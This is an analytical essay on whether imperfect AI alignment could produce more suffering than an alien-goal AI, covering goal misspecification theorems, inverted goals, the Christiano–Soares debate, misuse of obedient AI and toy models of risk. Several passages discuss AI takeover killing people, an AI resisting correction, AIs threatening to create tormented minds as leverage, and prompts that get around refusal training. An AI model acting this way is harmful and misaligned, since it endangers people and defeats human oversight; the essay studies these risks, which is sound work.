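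The main theorem gives two conditions under which the loss can be much worse. First, for any level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level must be compact. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one neglected attribute must have a low enough minimum. If both conditions hold, the robot will eventually push the person's utility to or below any level we choose, however low. If the first condition fails, this guarantee fails too.

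To see how the loss can grow, suppose the amounts of diamonds and comfort must add up to 2 units, and s units of either give a utility of 1 − e^(−s). Each unit gained then adds less utility than the one before, and each unit lost removes more. One unit of each gives a total utility of about 1.26. A robot that values only diamonds might move to 3 units of diamonds and −1 of comfort, where negative comfort means discomfort. Total utility falls to about −0.77. At 5 and −3, it is about −18, and the robot will keep trading comfort for diamonds until comfort reaches its minimum.

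The effect of that minimum on people depends on the attribute. The minimum number of living people is zero, which means extinction. The minimum for variety is endless sameness, which could be dull without being painful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a final state with every neglected attribute at its minimum "may not even be suboptimal". Mass suffering follows only if the minimum is misery, the AI's other goals keep minds in existence, and making those minds miserable saves resources. An AI would gain nothing by removing comforts that use no resources.

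The theorem applies both to a near miss, such as a goal that leaves out one attribute in a hundred, and to an alien goal, such as one that leaves out ninety-nine, but it does not show which would cause more suffering.

It also assumes that nobody changes the robot's goal after it starts. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates can make people better off if the robot does not waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. A robot that leaves the unmentioned attributes as they are also avoids the problem. A missing value would cause lasting harm only if the AI had no such limits and could resist correction.

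Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who also works at MIRI, imagine an AI that has every human value except a liking for novelty. It would repeat the same "best" day forever. They consider this a catastrophe, but if the day is pleasant, nobody would have to suffer. The example is from *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

They also doubt that it could happen, because engineers who could give an AI every good value except one could almost certainly keep it from acting until they had finished. This is a serious objection to any near miss that requires an extremely accurate goal, including SignFlip. It is weaker against MisconfiguredMinds, since an AI could have the goal of creating happy minds without sharing most other human values.

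### Whether slight kindness would be enough

An AI might care about people only slightly. In the comments under Soares's post *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued about how such an AI would treat people. Christiano objected to the view that a misaligned AI would care so little about humans that it would kill them all. He measured kindness by the share of its resources that an agent would spend helping weaker agents get what they want. He thought humans would spend far more than a millionth of theirs. Since humans are the only intelligent minds we have observed, he found it strange to be confident that an AI would spend less than a trillionth.

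Even a tiny share could matter because sparing people would take few resources. In a comment on Soares's earlier post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth. He still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 percent chance of killing billions of people, since an AI might kill them while fighting for control or have other preferences that conflicted with their survival.

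Soares replied that an AI could care about people without treating them as they would want. For example, he might satisfy the preferences of every fish for five dollars, but he would rather spend the money on helping the fish develop into creatures that understood friendship. An AI might likewise prefer to change humans. Or it might grant people's wishes so literally that only the most careful people survived. Soares thought an AI could care about weaker agents in many ways, most of which would still end with everyone dead.

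Christiano answered that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to what others want. If people try to help some creatures and find that the creatures hate the help, they try something else. An AI would not need a complete theory of human values to know that people do not want it to kill them.

The exchange moved Soares somewhat toward the view that a misaligned AI would keep existing people around and "warp them in some direction it prefers" instead of killing them. For premise 2, this means that an AI that cares a little about people is more likely to let them survive, but they won't necessarily live well.

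Another participant asked why an AI that is slightly kind might not also take slight pleasure in its enemies' suffering or in having power over others. For purely selfish reasons, this participant might prefer that the AI kill everyone. Christiano thought AI was much less likely than humans to develop spite, because spite would bring it little benefit during training. The participant suggested that an AI might still become spiteful from competing with other AIs or from attempts to teach it a sense of justice. Christiano remained unsure whether misaligned AI would raise the risk of astronomical suffering at all.

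If Anyone Builds It describes other ways things could go wrong if an AI cared slightly about humans. The AI might satisfy people's desire for revenge along with their better desires, and so fill their world with cruelty. It might move human minds into a computer and leave them alone, so that the first to master their new environment ruled the others until the stars died out. Either future could contain terrible suffering. But an AI might also decide that all animals count almost equally and build a paradise for nematode worms, or grant a wish that destroyed humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict any of these outcomes, and they expect a real AI would probably not care about humans even this much.

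In a later post, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the author guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half the people alive would die in expectation, with about a 25 percent chance of extinction. The author thinks it more likely than not that such AIs would be at least slightly motivated to keep people alive, perhaps because they cared a little or could gain something in trade. AIs might also develop goals about people because humans are so prominent in their training. The author thinks this could make the future somewhat worse than an empty one, but probably much less bad than one optimized for suffering.

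A commenter disputes that an AI that cared slightly about humans would devote a small share of its resources to them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents always buys peaches, instead of buying apples one percent of the time. An AI that slightly liked having people around might likewise use every galaxy for something it liked better. The post's author replies that by slight caring he means being willing to give up a little, and that humans often show this kind of concern. If the commenter is right about AIs, many with a little concern for humans would act just like AIs with none.

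### The worst few near misses

Most errors in giving an AI human values may therefore lead to nothing worse than an alien goal would. In 2018, Gloor similarly concluded that most flawed attempts would probably cause about as much suffering as an AI with random goals, but that a few particularly unlucky ones could lead to exceptionally bad futures. The cases above fit his judgement, since a missing value can end in death or unconsciousness, and a confused idea of happiness can produce systems that feel nothing. The remaining suffering in such futures would come mainly from workers, simulations and conflicts, as it would under an alien goal.

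Even so, a few extremely bad outcomes could make near misses much worse on average. Suppose a typical alien goal led to a millionth of the greatest possible amount of suffering, and a fully inverted goal led to all of it. If one near miss in a million were fully inverted and the rest caused only as much suffering as alien goals, near misses would cause about twice as much suffering on average as alien goals. If one in a thousand were inverted, they would cause about a thousand times as much.

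Less extreme errors would have to be much more common to have such an effect. If one near miss in a thousand caused ten times as much suffering as an alien goal, the average would rise by less than one percent. Premise 2 is therefore plausible if it means that a near miss can be worse than an alien goal, but probably false if it means that most would be. Whether near misses are worse on average depends on how common and how severe the worst few are, and nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

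## Whether full alignment removes the risk

The argument's third premise is that a fully aligned AI leads to little suffering. Hardly anyone wants suffering on a vast scale, so an AI that shared people's goals should not aim to cause it. But people often overlook suffering or put up with it, and some would use an obedient AI to do harm.

### Why an aligned AI would prevent suffering

Unlike an indifferent AI, an AI that shared ordinary human concern about suffering would give up some efficiency to avoid causing it. Gloor wrote in 2018 that such an AI might still simulate the history of life, but it would run fewer simulations or make them slightly less detailed. It would also accept slightly less efficient robots if they were happy most of the time. An aligned AI that controlled the future could also stop anyone else from running painful simulations.

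DiGiovanni gives further reasons for optimism. If alignment succeeds, future people will probably be willing and able to end familiar causes of suffering, such as poverty and congenital disease. Digital minds may come to outnumber biological ones because they take fewer resources to create, and their makers could design them to be happy.

This is a good argument that an aligned AI would prevent suffering that people recognize and dislike, but it applies much less to suffering that people do not notice or that they accept for the sake of something else.

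### Animals and digital minds

Most people who buy meat would prefer that animals did not suffer, but they buy it anyway. An AI that copied their priorities exactly would keep factory farms running until something cheaper replaced them.

People have often been blind to suffering that later generations found appalling. In Victorian London, some opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth worried that it might give women improper sexual dreams, which they thought mattered more than the pain. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that few past societies, if any, were free of atrocities such as the routine torture of criminals or prisoners of war. The article argues that it would be suspicious if atrocities had been everywhere throughout history and then ended thirty years ago. Wealth does not reliably end extreme suffering, which exists today alongside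 great abundance. Leighton, in *Governing to prevent the worst suffering*, gives the example of dying patients who cannot get morphine.

In *The Animal Gap in AI Governance*, Stewart describes a review of intergovernmental AI frameworks he did with Ronen Bar. Few of the frameworks mention animals, and those that do usually treat them as a resource for humans or as part of an ecosystem. This is some evidence of whose interests an AI's makers would think to include, though the frameworks don't determine what the AI will value.

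An AI with an alien goal would not care about animals or digital minds either, but it would lack people's desire to create minds. Gloor suggested that humans might simulate nature because they find it beautiful, or fill virtual-reality games with characters who can feel. DiGiovanni added that people who value wild nature might spread it to other planets, along with predation and disease. A paperclip maximizer would do these things only if they helped it make paperclips.

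Even a very good future could therefore contain enormous suffering. Gloor gave the example of a vast population where 99 percent are very well off and 1 percent suffer greatly. At 10²⁵ minds per star, 1 percent is 10²³ suffering minds, ten thousand times as many minds as the paperclip maximizer in the earlier example would run. The percentages are arbitrary, but they show that a future most people would welcome could contain more suffering than one with no people in it.

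One reply is that a rich civilization that could make 99 percent of its minds happy could presumably also redesign the other 1 percent or stop creating minds like them. The suffering would last only if people failed to recognize it or wanted something that required it, such as real predators hunting real prey. Moral progress makes both less likely, and DiGiovanni notes that people have gradually extended moral concern to more kinds of beings.

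But the number of animals on factory farms grew during the same period. Digital minds might be even easier to overlook, because they need not have faces or cry out. Gloor worried that people might build a definition of suffering into an AI too early, and that it might exclude, for example, simple digital minds resembling insects. He allowed that excluding them might be reasonable, since such minds may feel nothing.

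Alignment work might also harm AIs. If some AIs can suffer, developers might wrong them by deceiving them in tests, destroying those that fail or training them with something like pain. The number of AIs harmed during development would be small compared with the populations above, unless developers later used the same methods on every AI worker.

### The argument from farmed animals

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI increases the suffering of farmed animals. Farms would hardly exist without humans to run them, and an AI that disempowered humanity would almost certainly end them. Preventing an AI takeover would therefore let the suffering on farms continue until humans abolished animal farming themselves. They might do so fairly soon, but the suffering before then would still be added.

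For human survival to be good for animals overall, humans would have to help wild animals more than they harm farmed ones. The essay considers several ways this could happen. People might deliberately improve life in the wild, but they may never care enough to do it on a large scale, and their attempts could backfire. Or they might unintentionally reduce wild populations, which would help if most wild animals have lives so bad that it would be better for them not to be born. The essay cites a writer who is about 65 percent confident that their lives are this bad, but objects that nothing makes 65 percent more reasonable than 37 percent. Wild animals far outnumber farmed ones, but the essay points out that the outcome depends on how many of them humans would help, and by how much.

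The essay claims that nobody has good reason to presume AI safety is good for animals, and it favours suspending judgement. It does not conclude that AI safety is bad for animals, or that people should stop working on it, which they might support for the sake of humans.

The essay also sets aside futures in which human survival is bad for digital minds, and those minds could make up most of the total. Even killing 70 billion land animals a year for a million years would come to 7 × 10¹⁶ animals, less than a hundred-millionth of the number of minds that one star could support. The figure leaves out fish and insects, but farming that stays on Earth could not by itself make an aligned future as bad as the worst near misses. The essay's argument is more relevant to premise 3, as evidence of how humans treat beings under their control.

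### A blind spot in AI governance

In their paper on moral blind spots, Leighton and Veldran argue that the underlying problem is one of values, because societies do not make preventing suffering a priority. They sort the possible causes of AI-driven suffering into three categories:

| Category | Some of the scenarios they list |
|---|---|
| Human misuse of AI | Repressive surveillance and punishment; autonomous weapons; more efficient factory farming; suffering AIs as a by-product |
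| Uncontrolled, misaligned AI | Exploiting humans as resources; suffering as a side effect of another goal; inflicting suffering to make people comply; killing all sentient beings out of supposed kindness |
| Uncontrolled AI aligned with flawed values | Locking in present practices; copying lives that contain severe, chronic suffering; spreading factory farming and wild-animal suffering; creating digital suffering as a by-product or as a tactic in a conflict |

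Better technical alignment mainly helps with the second category. It does little about the third, where the AI has the values its makers intended and those values are the problem. It could also make misuse easier. Leighton and Veldran urge governments and developers to assess how AI systems affect suffering, keep responsible human control over them and cooperate internationally around compassionate values.

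The table gives no likelihoods for these scenarios, which vary greatly in scale. Copying miserable lives or creating suffering digital minds could cause suffering approaching that of a galaxy full of unhappy minds. Unemployment and addictive products, which the table also lists under misuse, cause real misery but could not come close to that scale.

### Obedience to cruel or careless people

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that getting artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do what its designers or users want could reduce the risk of an AI takeover while raising the risk of catastrophic misuse. They define AGI as AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. A would-be dictator could not rely on a misaligned AGI to help, but an AGI aligned with that person would carry out the plan.

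The following alignment techniques all give people finer control over how an AI behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to train the first. Direct preference optimization trains the model on the comparisons without a second model. Constitutional AI uses feedback from a language model in place of human feedback. Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly, for example by inserting a pattern associated with honesty.

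None of these techniques requires the user to have good aims. The same kind of intervention that makes a model more honest can also make it less honest. *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* acknowledges that its method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that users keep finding prompts that get around this training, and that a small amount of further training can undo it. The damage someone can do depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can use a model can try hostile prompts, but representation engineering requires access to the model's internal activity. Developers have that access, as does anyone who steals the model or downloads a published copy.

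Corrigibility has a similar drawback. A corrigible AI lets people correct its goals, which is useful if the goals are wrong, but it also lets the wrong people replace good goals with bad ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider robustness research less risky. This research aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable when it receives unfamiliar or hostile inputs, so it does not directly give anyone a new way to redirect the AI.

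Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss ways to avoid the trade-off. An AGI aligned with every being whose interests matter would have no outsiders to sacrifice, although someone might still retrain it to serve a smaller group. An AGI that aimed to resist misuse would probably succeed most of the time, but customers may not want an assistant that refuses orders. The two authors are more hopeful about governance, since slowing the race between developers and requiring independent risk assessments could reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse.

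They describe their conclusion as speculative, and it concerns catastrophes in general. A dictator who wanted wealth and obedience might cause terrible suffering on Earth without spreading it across galaxies. For misuse to cause as much suffering as the worst near misses, the people in control would have to want suffering or be willing to create a great many minds without caring how those minds felt.

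Some people want others to suffer. DiGiovanni cites research showing that sadism tends to accompany psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, so people who enjoy cruelty may also be unusually manipulative and eager for power. A desire for revenge is much more common, and a ruler with advanced technology could punish enemies for as long as the regime lasted.

Sharing power widely would not necessarily solve the problem. Gloor imagined a future in which everyone, including a few sadists, receives vast resources to use as they like. If one person in a million used their share to create tormented minds, a millionth of all resources would go to causing suffering deliberately. The paperclip maximizer in the earlier example devoted the same fraction to minds of any kind, including those that did not suffer.

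A rule against creating tormented minds would prevent this, and most people would probably support one. An AI aligned with humanity as a whole might therefore enforce the rule even if a few people objected, while an AI that only obeyed its owner would have no reason to enforce it.

### Threats against an aligned AI

Caring about suffering also makes an AI easier to threaten. Suppose an aligned AI and a paperclip maximizer each control part of a galaxy. The paperclip maximizer has no interest in causing suffering, but it could threaten to create billions of tormented minds unless the aligned AI gave up some of its territory. The aligned AI might give in, and if it refused, the paperclip maximizer might carry out the threat so that others would believe its future threats.

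Gloor included this danger among the ways that "almost getting everything right" could end badly. The aligned AI would not cause the suffering itself, but nobody would threaten to cause it if every AI were indifferent to it. Even a perfectly accurate goal offers no protection, since the better an AI understands what people find unbearable, the more vulnerable it is to such threats.

The danger depends on the aligned AI having a rival. If it is the only powerful AI, nobody on Earth can threaten it, though it might later meet an alien civilization. Even with a rival, it could make threats pointless by becoming known for never giving in to them. Building tormented minds uses resources, so a paperclip maximizer that expected to gain nothing from them would use those resources to make paperclips instead.

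A policy of refusing to give in to threats works only if rivals believe it. They might think the aligned AI is bluffing, or commit to a threat before learning of its policy. Trade would leave both sides better off than a failed threat, and DiGiovanni recommends research on how AIs with different goals can cooperate. Such research could make an aligned AI safer, but it is separate from giving the AI the right values.

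### What people want now and what they would want after reflection

Much of the disagreement over premise 3 comes from two meanings of "what people want". An AI might follow people's present wishes, including those based on prejudice or mistakes, or it might follow the wishes they would have if they knew more and had thought carefully. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a version of the second aim, which he called humanity's coherent extrapolated volition.

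The second aim makes premise 3 much more plausible. Someone who buys factory-farmed meat but hates cruelty might stop buying it after learning how the animals live. People who understood which digital minds can suffer might insist on protecting those minds. An AI that followed people's considered wishes could avoid many moral blind spots that an AI following their present wishes would preserve.

But reflection does not guarantee compassion. The result could depend on whose wishes the AI starts from, and animals and digital minds have no obvious way to influence that. The people in charge might also mistake a moral improvement for a fault. Those Victorian opponents of anaesthesia might have tried to repair an AI that recommended it, even if they would eventually have agreed with it.

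Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call an AI statically aligned if its goals match people's current goals, and dynamically aligned if it keeps up with later changes in those goals. A statically aligned AI could lock in today's treatment of animals. A dynamically aligned AI could follow moral progress, but it would also follow people whose values got worse, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it is easier to misuse.

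The risk also depends on when people settle space. DiGiovanni warns that if they do so before they have reflected enough, the distances between their civilizations could make it very hard to coordinate on reducing suffering. Moral progress on one planet might then fail to help minds in another galaxy.

### How this changes the claim

Premise 3 is most plausible for an AI that follows humanity's considered values and has no dangerous rivals. It is much less plausible for an AI that carries out its owner's orders or preserves present attitudes. Tomasik's Center on Long-Term Risk essay leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would create more suffering on average.

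The amount of suffering that full alignment leads to affects whether the risk falls after rising. Suppose alien goals lead to 1 unit of suffering on average and near misses to 5. If full alignment leads to almost none, the risk rises and then falls below its starting point. If it leads to 3 units, the risk falls only part of the way. If it leads to 5, the risk rises and levels off. If it leads to more than 5, the risk keeps rising until full alignment. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

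Full alignment may lower the risk of the worst outcomes even if it does not lower average suffering. A fully aligned AI cannot have an inverted goal, and most people would forbid deliberate torture even if they overlooked the misery of simple digital minds. Suffering would be as intense as under an inverted goal only if a cruel person controlled the AI or a rival carried out a threat against it.

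## When the risk curve has a peak

The argument's fourth premise is that alignment research takes AI from alien goals through near misses to full alignment. Even if it does, the total risk of mass suffering need not rise along the way.

### Tomasik's curve

On the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik compares near-miss risk to the Laffer curve, which shows how much money a government raises at each tax rate. A rate of zero raises nothing, and in theory so does a rate of 100 percent, because people have no reason to earn money they cannot keep. Revenue peaks at some rate in between.

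Tomasik's version of the curve plots the risk of a near miss against how much alignment research humanity does. He assumes that without any research, the future would resemble one shaped by a paperclip maximizer. Nobody would have pointed the AI toward human values, so it could not narrowly miss them. With perfect research, the AI would be fully aligned, so it would not miss them either. Near misses are possible only between these extremes, so the risk must peak there.

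This peak nearly follows from the definition of a near miss. A student who hands in a blank exam will not fail by one mark, nor will one who answers everything correctly, so the chance of failing by one mark must be highest for someone in between. But this is no reason to study less, because failing by one mark is no worse than failing by fifty.

We likewise can't infer from the shape of Tomasik's curve how bad near misses are, or how likely they become at the peak. Its left end also depends on the assumption that an AI built without alignment research would have an alien goal. Companies that ignored this research would still want AIs that did what customers asked, and even crude attempts to build them might produce goals about humans. The curve would then start well above zero. If crude attempts were the most likely to end in a near miss, more research would lower the risk from the beginning.

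Tomasik warns that the curve also leaves out suffering from other sources, including the by-products of alien goals. Alignment research reduces this suffering from the start by making alien goals less likely. Total suffering is therefore the sum of a hump-shaped curve and a falling one. If the second curve falls steeply enough, the total falls throughout instead of peaking.

### How far an inverted goal is from the right one

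Tomasik measures progress by the amount of research, but the same amount of research can leave very different risks. A commenter on the forum post *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* doubts that doing only 95 percent of the necessary work would be likely to lead to SignFlip or MisconfiguredMinds. That depends on which 5 percent is missing. Leaving out the tests that would catch a wrong sign could be disastrous, but leaving out work that would only make a safe AI cheaper to run might do no harm.

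We could instead measure alignment by how much correct information about human values the AI's goal contains. By this measure, an inverted goal is very close to full alignment, because only its sign is wrong.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives a mathematical reason to think the two are close. In the paper, an AI watches a person and tries to work out what they want. It must separate the person's goal from their "planner", the way they turn a goal into actions, including any mistakes. Someone who eats when hungry may want food and choose sensibly, but the same behaviour fits someone who wants to starve and always chooses the worst way to do it. Reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged, so the AI cannot find out which explanation is right by watching for longer.

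Simplicity does little to help us choose between the two explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A short extra instruction can turn a program for the sensible explanation into one with the goal and the planner reversed, so the two explanations are about equally simple. This result is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and a strange enough language could make any explanation short.

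Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the AI needs some assumptions about people that it cannot get from observation. One such assumption, that people mostly act for their goals and not against them, would rule out the reversed explanation. Their result therefore shows that an AI could learn a great deal about a person and still have the person's goal backwards because of one wrong assumption, but not that this is likely to happen.

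The result is different if we measure how far the AI's ranking of possible futures agrees with ours. Comparing the scores that two goals give would not work. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that multiplying a goal and its opposite by a small enough number brings all their scores as close to zero as we like, so the scores barely differ even though the two goals still rank everything in opposite order.

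*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses a better measure, which *STARC* (2023) introduced. The measure compares how two goals rank policies, which are rules for what to do in each situation. The calculation first removes differences between the goals that do not affect this ranking. It then scales both goals to the same size, treats them as lists of numbers and takes half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the goals rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite order.

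An AI indifferent between all policies would be at a distance of exactly 0.5 from us. Skalse and Abate say that unrelated goals are also about 0.5 apart, although their formula gives about 0.71 for two goals at right angles. Either way, a goal like making paperclips is somewhere in the middle of the scale, and an inverted goal is as far from ours as possible. An AI that moved steadily along this scale from an alien goal toward full alignment would always be moving away from an inverted goal, but it could still pass through milder near misses.

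The distance also limits how much harm a wrong goal can do. Suppose an AI replaces one policy with another that it ranks at least as high. By our values, the loss is at most

U × (value of our best policy − value of our worst policy) × distance,

where U is a positive constant. As the distance shrinks to zero, so does the greatest possible loss. Risk must therefore fall eventually if research keeps bringing the AI's ranking closer to ours.

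But the AI may have to be extremely close to the best policy before this helps much. The gap between the best and worst policies is enormous if the worst one fills galaxies with suffering. Suppose the worst future contains a million times as much suffering as we would otherwise expect. An AI that falls short of the best policy by 1 percent of the gap could then cause at least ten thousand times as much suffering as we would otherwise expect.

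A small mistake in learning can also cause a very large jump on this scale. In an example from Skalse and Abate, two people move around a grid with a slippery floor. A step to the right takes them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability. One person gets a point for any move to the right and loses a point for any move to the left. The other loses a point for moving straight right but gets two for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. On the slippery floor, a step to the right earns either person one point on average, so they behave identically.

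On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first person would go right and the second would go left. An AI that had watched the first person only on the slippery floor could not tell which of the two goals that person had. If it guessed wrong, it would do the opposite of what they wanted once the floor dried. Few people have preferences as strange as the second person's, and the AI could learn more by watching on both floors. But the example shows that faulty learning could produce an inverted goal, without a cosmic ray or a typing error.

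Inverted goals are therefore very close to full alignment if we measure how much correct information they contain, but at the opposite end of the scale if we compare how they rank outcomes. Neither scale shows how an AI's goal would change as its makers improved it.

The order in which the AI learns things could matter too. Arbital suggests that people labeling an AI's training examples could give death and anything worse than death the same label, "bad". The AI could then learn a lot about what people want without learning which futures they would hate most, so it wouldn't get much closer to a dangerous inversion. The entry warns, though, that the AI might still work out which futures those are in some other way.

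### A model with three outcomes

A simple model shows what a peak in total suffering requires. Its numbers are arbitrary and serve only as an illustration. Let s_w be the expected suffering under an alien goal, which misses human values widely. Let s_n be the expected suffering under a near miss, and s_h the expected suffering under full alignment, which hits the target. Suppose a piece of research moves probability a from alien goals to near misses, and probability b from near misses to full alignment. Expected suffering changes by

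a(s_n − s_w) − b(s_n − s_h).

If near misses are the worst of the three outcomes, the a term is the suffering the research adds, and the b term is the suffering it prevents. Suppose s_w = 1, s_n = 5 and s_h = 0.5. Research that moves 3 percentage points from alien goals to near misses and 2 points from near misses to full alignment increases suffering by 0.03 units. If it moves 2 points into near misses and 3 points out of them, it reduces suffering by 0.055 units. Research that turned alien goals directly into full alignment would make a and b equal and reduce suffering immediately.

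To draw a whole curve, suppose that alignment takes two independent steps, and that each succeeds with probability t. If both steps fail, the AI has an alien goal. If only one succeeds, the result is a near miss, and if both succeed, the AI is fully aligned. The probabilities of these outcomes are (1 − t)², 2t(1 − t) and t². As research improves, t rises from 0 to 1, and total expected suffering is

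(1 − t)² × 1 + 2t(1 − t) × 5 + t² × 0.5 = 1 + 8t − 8.5t².

This total peaks at about 2.9, nearly three times its starting level, when t is about 0.47. It does not fall below its starting level until t reaches about 0.94. In this example, stopping research halfway would leave the world much worse off than doing none, and research would reduce expected suffering only if it came close to complete success.

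But the peak depends on near misses being much worse than alien goals. If s_n is 0.8 instead of 5, the total is 1 − 0.4t − 0.1t², which falls as t increases. The probability of a near miss still rises to 50 percent and then falls, as in Tomasik's curve. The next part explains the table's third case, where s_n is 1.8.

| t | Chance of alien goal | Chance of near miss | Chance of full alignment | Total if s_n = 5 | Total if s_n = 0.8 | Total if s_n = 1.8 |
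|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 56% | 38% | 6% | 2.47 | 0.89 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.88 | 0.78 | 1.28 |
| 0.75 | 6% | 38% | 56% | 2.22 | 0.64 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In this model, total suffering has a peak between the two ends only if near misses are worse on average than both alien goals and full alignment. The peak is then at

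t = (s_n − s_w) / (2s_n − s_w − s_h).

The comparison with full alignment matters because s_h may be well above zero. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, for example, that aligned AI makes catastrophic misuse easier.

The two-step assumption also makes near misses very common, but real research might pass through this stage quickly. According to *Pessimistic Shard Theory*, people usually don't worry about partial alignment partly because they expect its lessons to lead easily to a full solution. We can test how much the frequency of near misses matters by keeping s_n at 5 and moving probability from near misses equally to alien goals and full alignment. If the probability of a near miss never exceeds 5 percent, the total peaks at only 1.04. If it never exceeds about 2.9 percent, the total has no peak, even though each near miss is still five times as bad as an alien goal.

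### One inverted goal in a million

A tiny chance of an inverted goal can bring the peak back. In the earlier case, a near miss causes 0.8 units of suffering and an alien goal causes 1. If one near miss in a million is fully inverted and causes a million units, the average for near misses rises by one unit, so s_n becomes 1.8. Total suffering is then 1 + 1.6t − 2.1t², which peaks at about 1.3 when t is about 0.38.

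Nearly every near miss causes less suffering than an alien goal would, but near misses cause more on average. One inverted goal in five million near misses would be enough to make the averages equal.

Whether this counts as a higher risk depends on what we mean by risk. In this example, the chance of an outcome worse than an alien goal peaks at t = 0.5 and never exceeds one in two million. Expected suffering peaks earlier, at t = 0.38, because it also includes suffering from alien goals, which research makes less likely.

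If risk means the worst possible outcome, the curve has no single peak. An inverted goal is possible at any t above 0 and below 1. By this measure, research that made an inverted goal a thousand times less likely would not reduce the risk. If we ignored outcomes with a chance below some cutoff, such as one in ten million, the risk would jump to its maximum at t = 0.05 and stay there until t = 0.95.

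The example also assumes that inverted goals are equally common among near misses at every stage. That is probably wrong, because an inverted goal leads to the worst possible future only if it describes human values very accurately. The danger from inverted goals should therefore grow as alignment improves. Suppose the share of near misses that are fully inverted is 5t² in a million, which is zero at the start and about five in a million near the end. Total suffering then falls slightly to about 0.97, rises to about 1.7 at t = 0.72, and falls to 0.5 by the end.

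On such a curve, early alignment work would help, but later work would do harm until t passed 0.72. Even if research had reduced the risk so far, more of it might raise the risk. But makers who can describe human values that accurately should also be good at catching a wrong sign. The share of inverted goals might then start to fall well before alignment was complete, which would lower the late peak and could remove it.

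### When concern for suffering could backfire

Tomasik's calculation about values that oppose suffering also multiplies a very small probability by a very large harm. If the future would by default contain a millionth of the maximum suffering, such values do more harm than good when they add more than a one-in-a-million chance of inversion.

Someone who wants more of something rare, such as paperclips, has much less to fear from an inverted AI, because it could take little away. Suffering is also rare compared with what is possible, but we want less of it, so an inverted AI could increase it far more than an aligned AI could reduce it.

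We can write the calculation in a more general form. Let d be the suffering we expect by default, as a share of the maximum, and let r be the share of it that the values would prevent. Let m be the suffering that an inverted AI would cause, also as a share of the maximum. If p is the chance of inversion that the values add, they do more harm than good when, roughly,

p × m > r × d.

Tomasik's version sets d at one in a million and both r and m at 1. The result depends directly on d. If the future would by default contain a thousandth of the maximum suffering, the values would do more good than harm as long as they added less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of inversion. If it would contain a billionth, the added chance would have to be below one in a billion. Nobody has good evidence for any of these figures.

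Setting r at 1 probably makes the values look better than they are, because it assumes they would prevent all the suffering otherwise expected. If they prevented only a tenth of it, a one-in-ten-million chance of inversion would be enough to cancel the benefit. Setting m at 1 probably makes the values look worse than they are, because an inverted AI might cause far less than the maximum suffering, perhaps because its description of suffering was rough or because other AIs limited its territory. If it caused 1 percent of the maximum, the chance of inversion would have to exceed one in ten thousand to outweigh the benefit.

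The value of p is the hardest to judge. Tomasik compares a world with values opposed to suffering to a world without them, and he counts the whole chance of SignFlip against these values. But almost everyone already hates pain, so an AI with ordinary human values would contain most of what a terrible inversion requires. A campaign for insects, for example, would extend the existing danger of SignFlip to insects if the AI learned to care about them.

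Concern for suffering could also make an inversion less likely, and the assumptions that make a tiny increase in that chance so harmful also make a tiny reduction equally valuable. Suppose people who cared about suffering developed better checks and reduced the chance of SignFlip from three in a million to two in a million. On Tomasik's figures, this would prevent as much expected suffering as removing all the suffering we expect by default.

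Tomasik suspects that concern for suffering is quite positive, at least among people who can research questions like this one. He is less sure about trying to build it explicitly into an AI. The formula supports this distinction, because a person who cares about suffering can help reduce p, while a more detailed description of suffering inside an AI may increase m.

He also gives an everyday example of compassion that backfires. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, a practice known as mercy release. Hunters now trap birds to sell for release, then wait to catch them again. If nobody cared about animals, this business would not exist. Tomasik presumes that, today, concern for animals still prevents more suffering than it causes. The number of birds hunters can catch limits how much suffering the practice causes, but an AI that controlled many galaxies would have no comparable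 limit.

### Safety measures that delay failure

Partial safety work could also do harm without a near miss. *Mediocre AI safety as existential risk* describes Ben Garfinkel's example of a house-cleaning robot. Nobody would want to use the robot until engineers could get it to clean the way people want. Garfinkel considers this good news, because it gives companies a strong reason to work on alignment before they sell anything. The post's concern is that companies will invest the profits from successful products in more capable AI. If their safety methods only work on weak systems, those methods will have helped fund systems that the companies cannot control.

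Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, make a more general argument of this kind. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but would not prevent the fall. Refusing is better, because she would break a few bones now instead of dying later.

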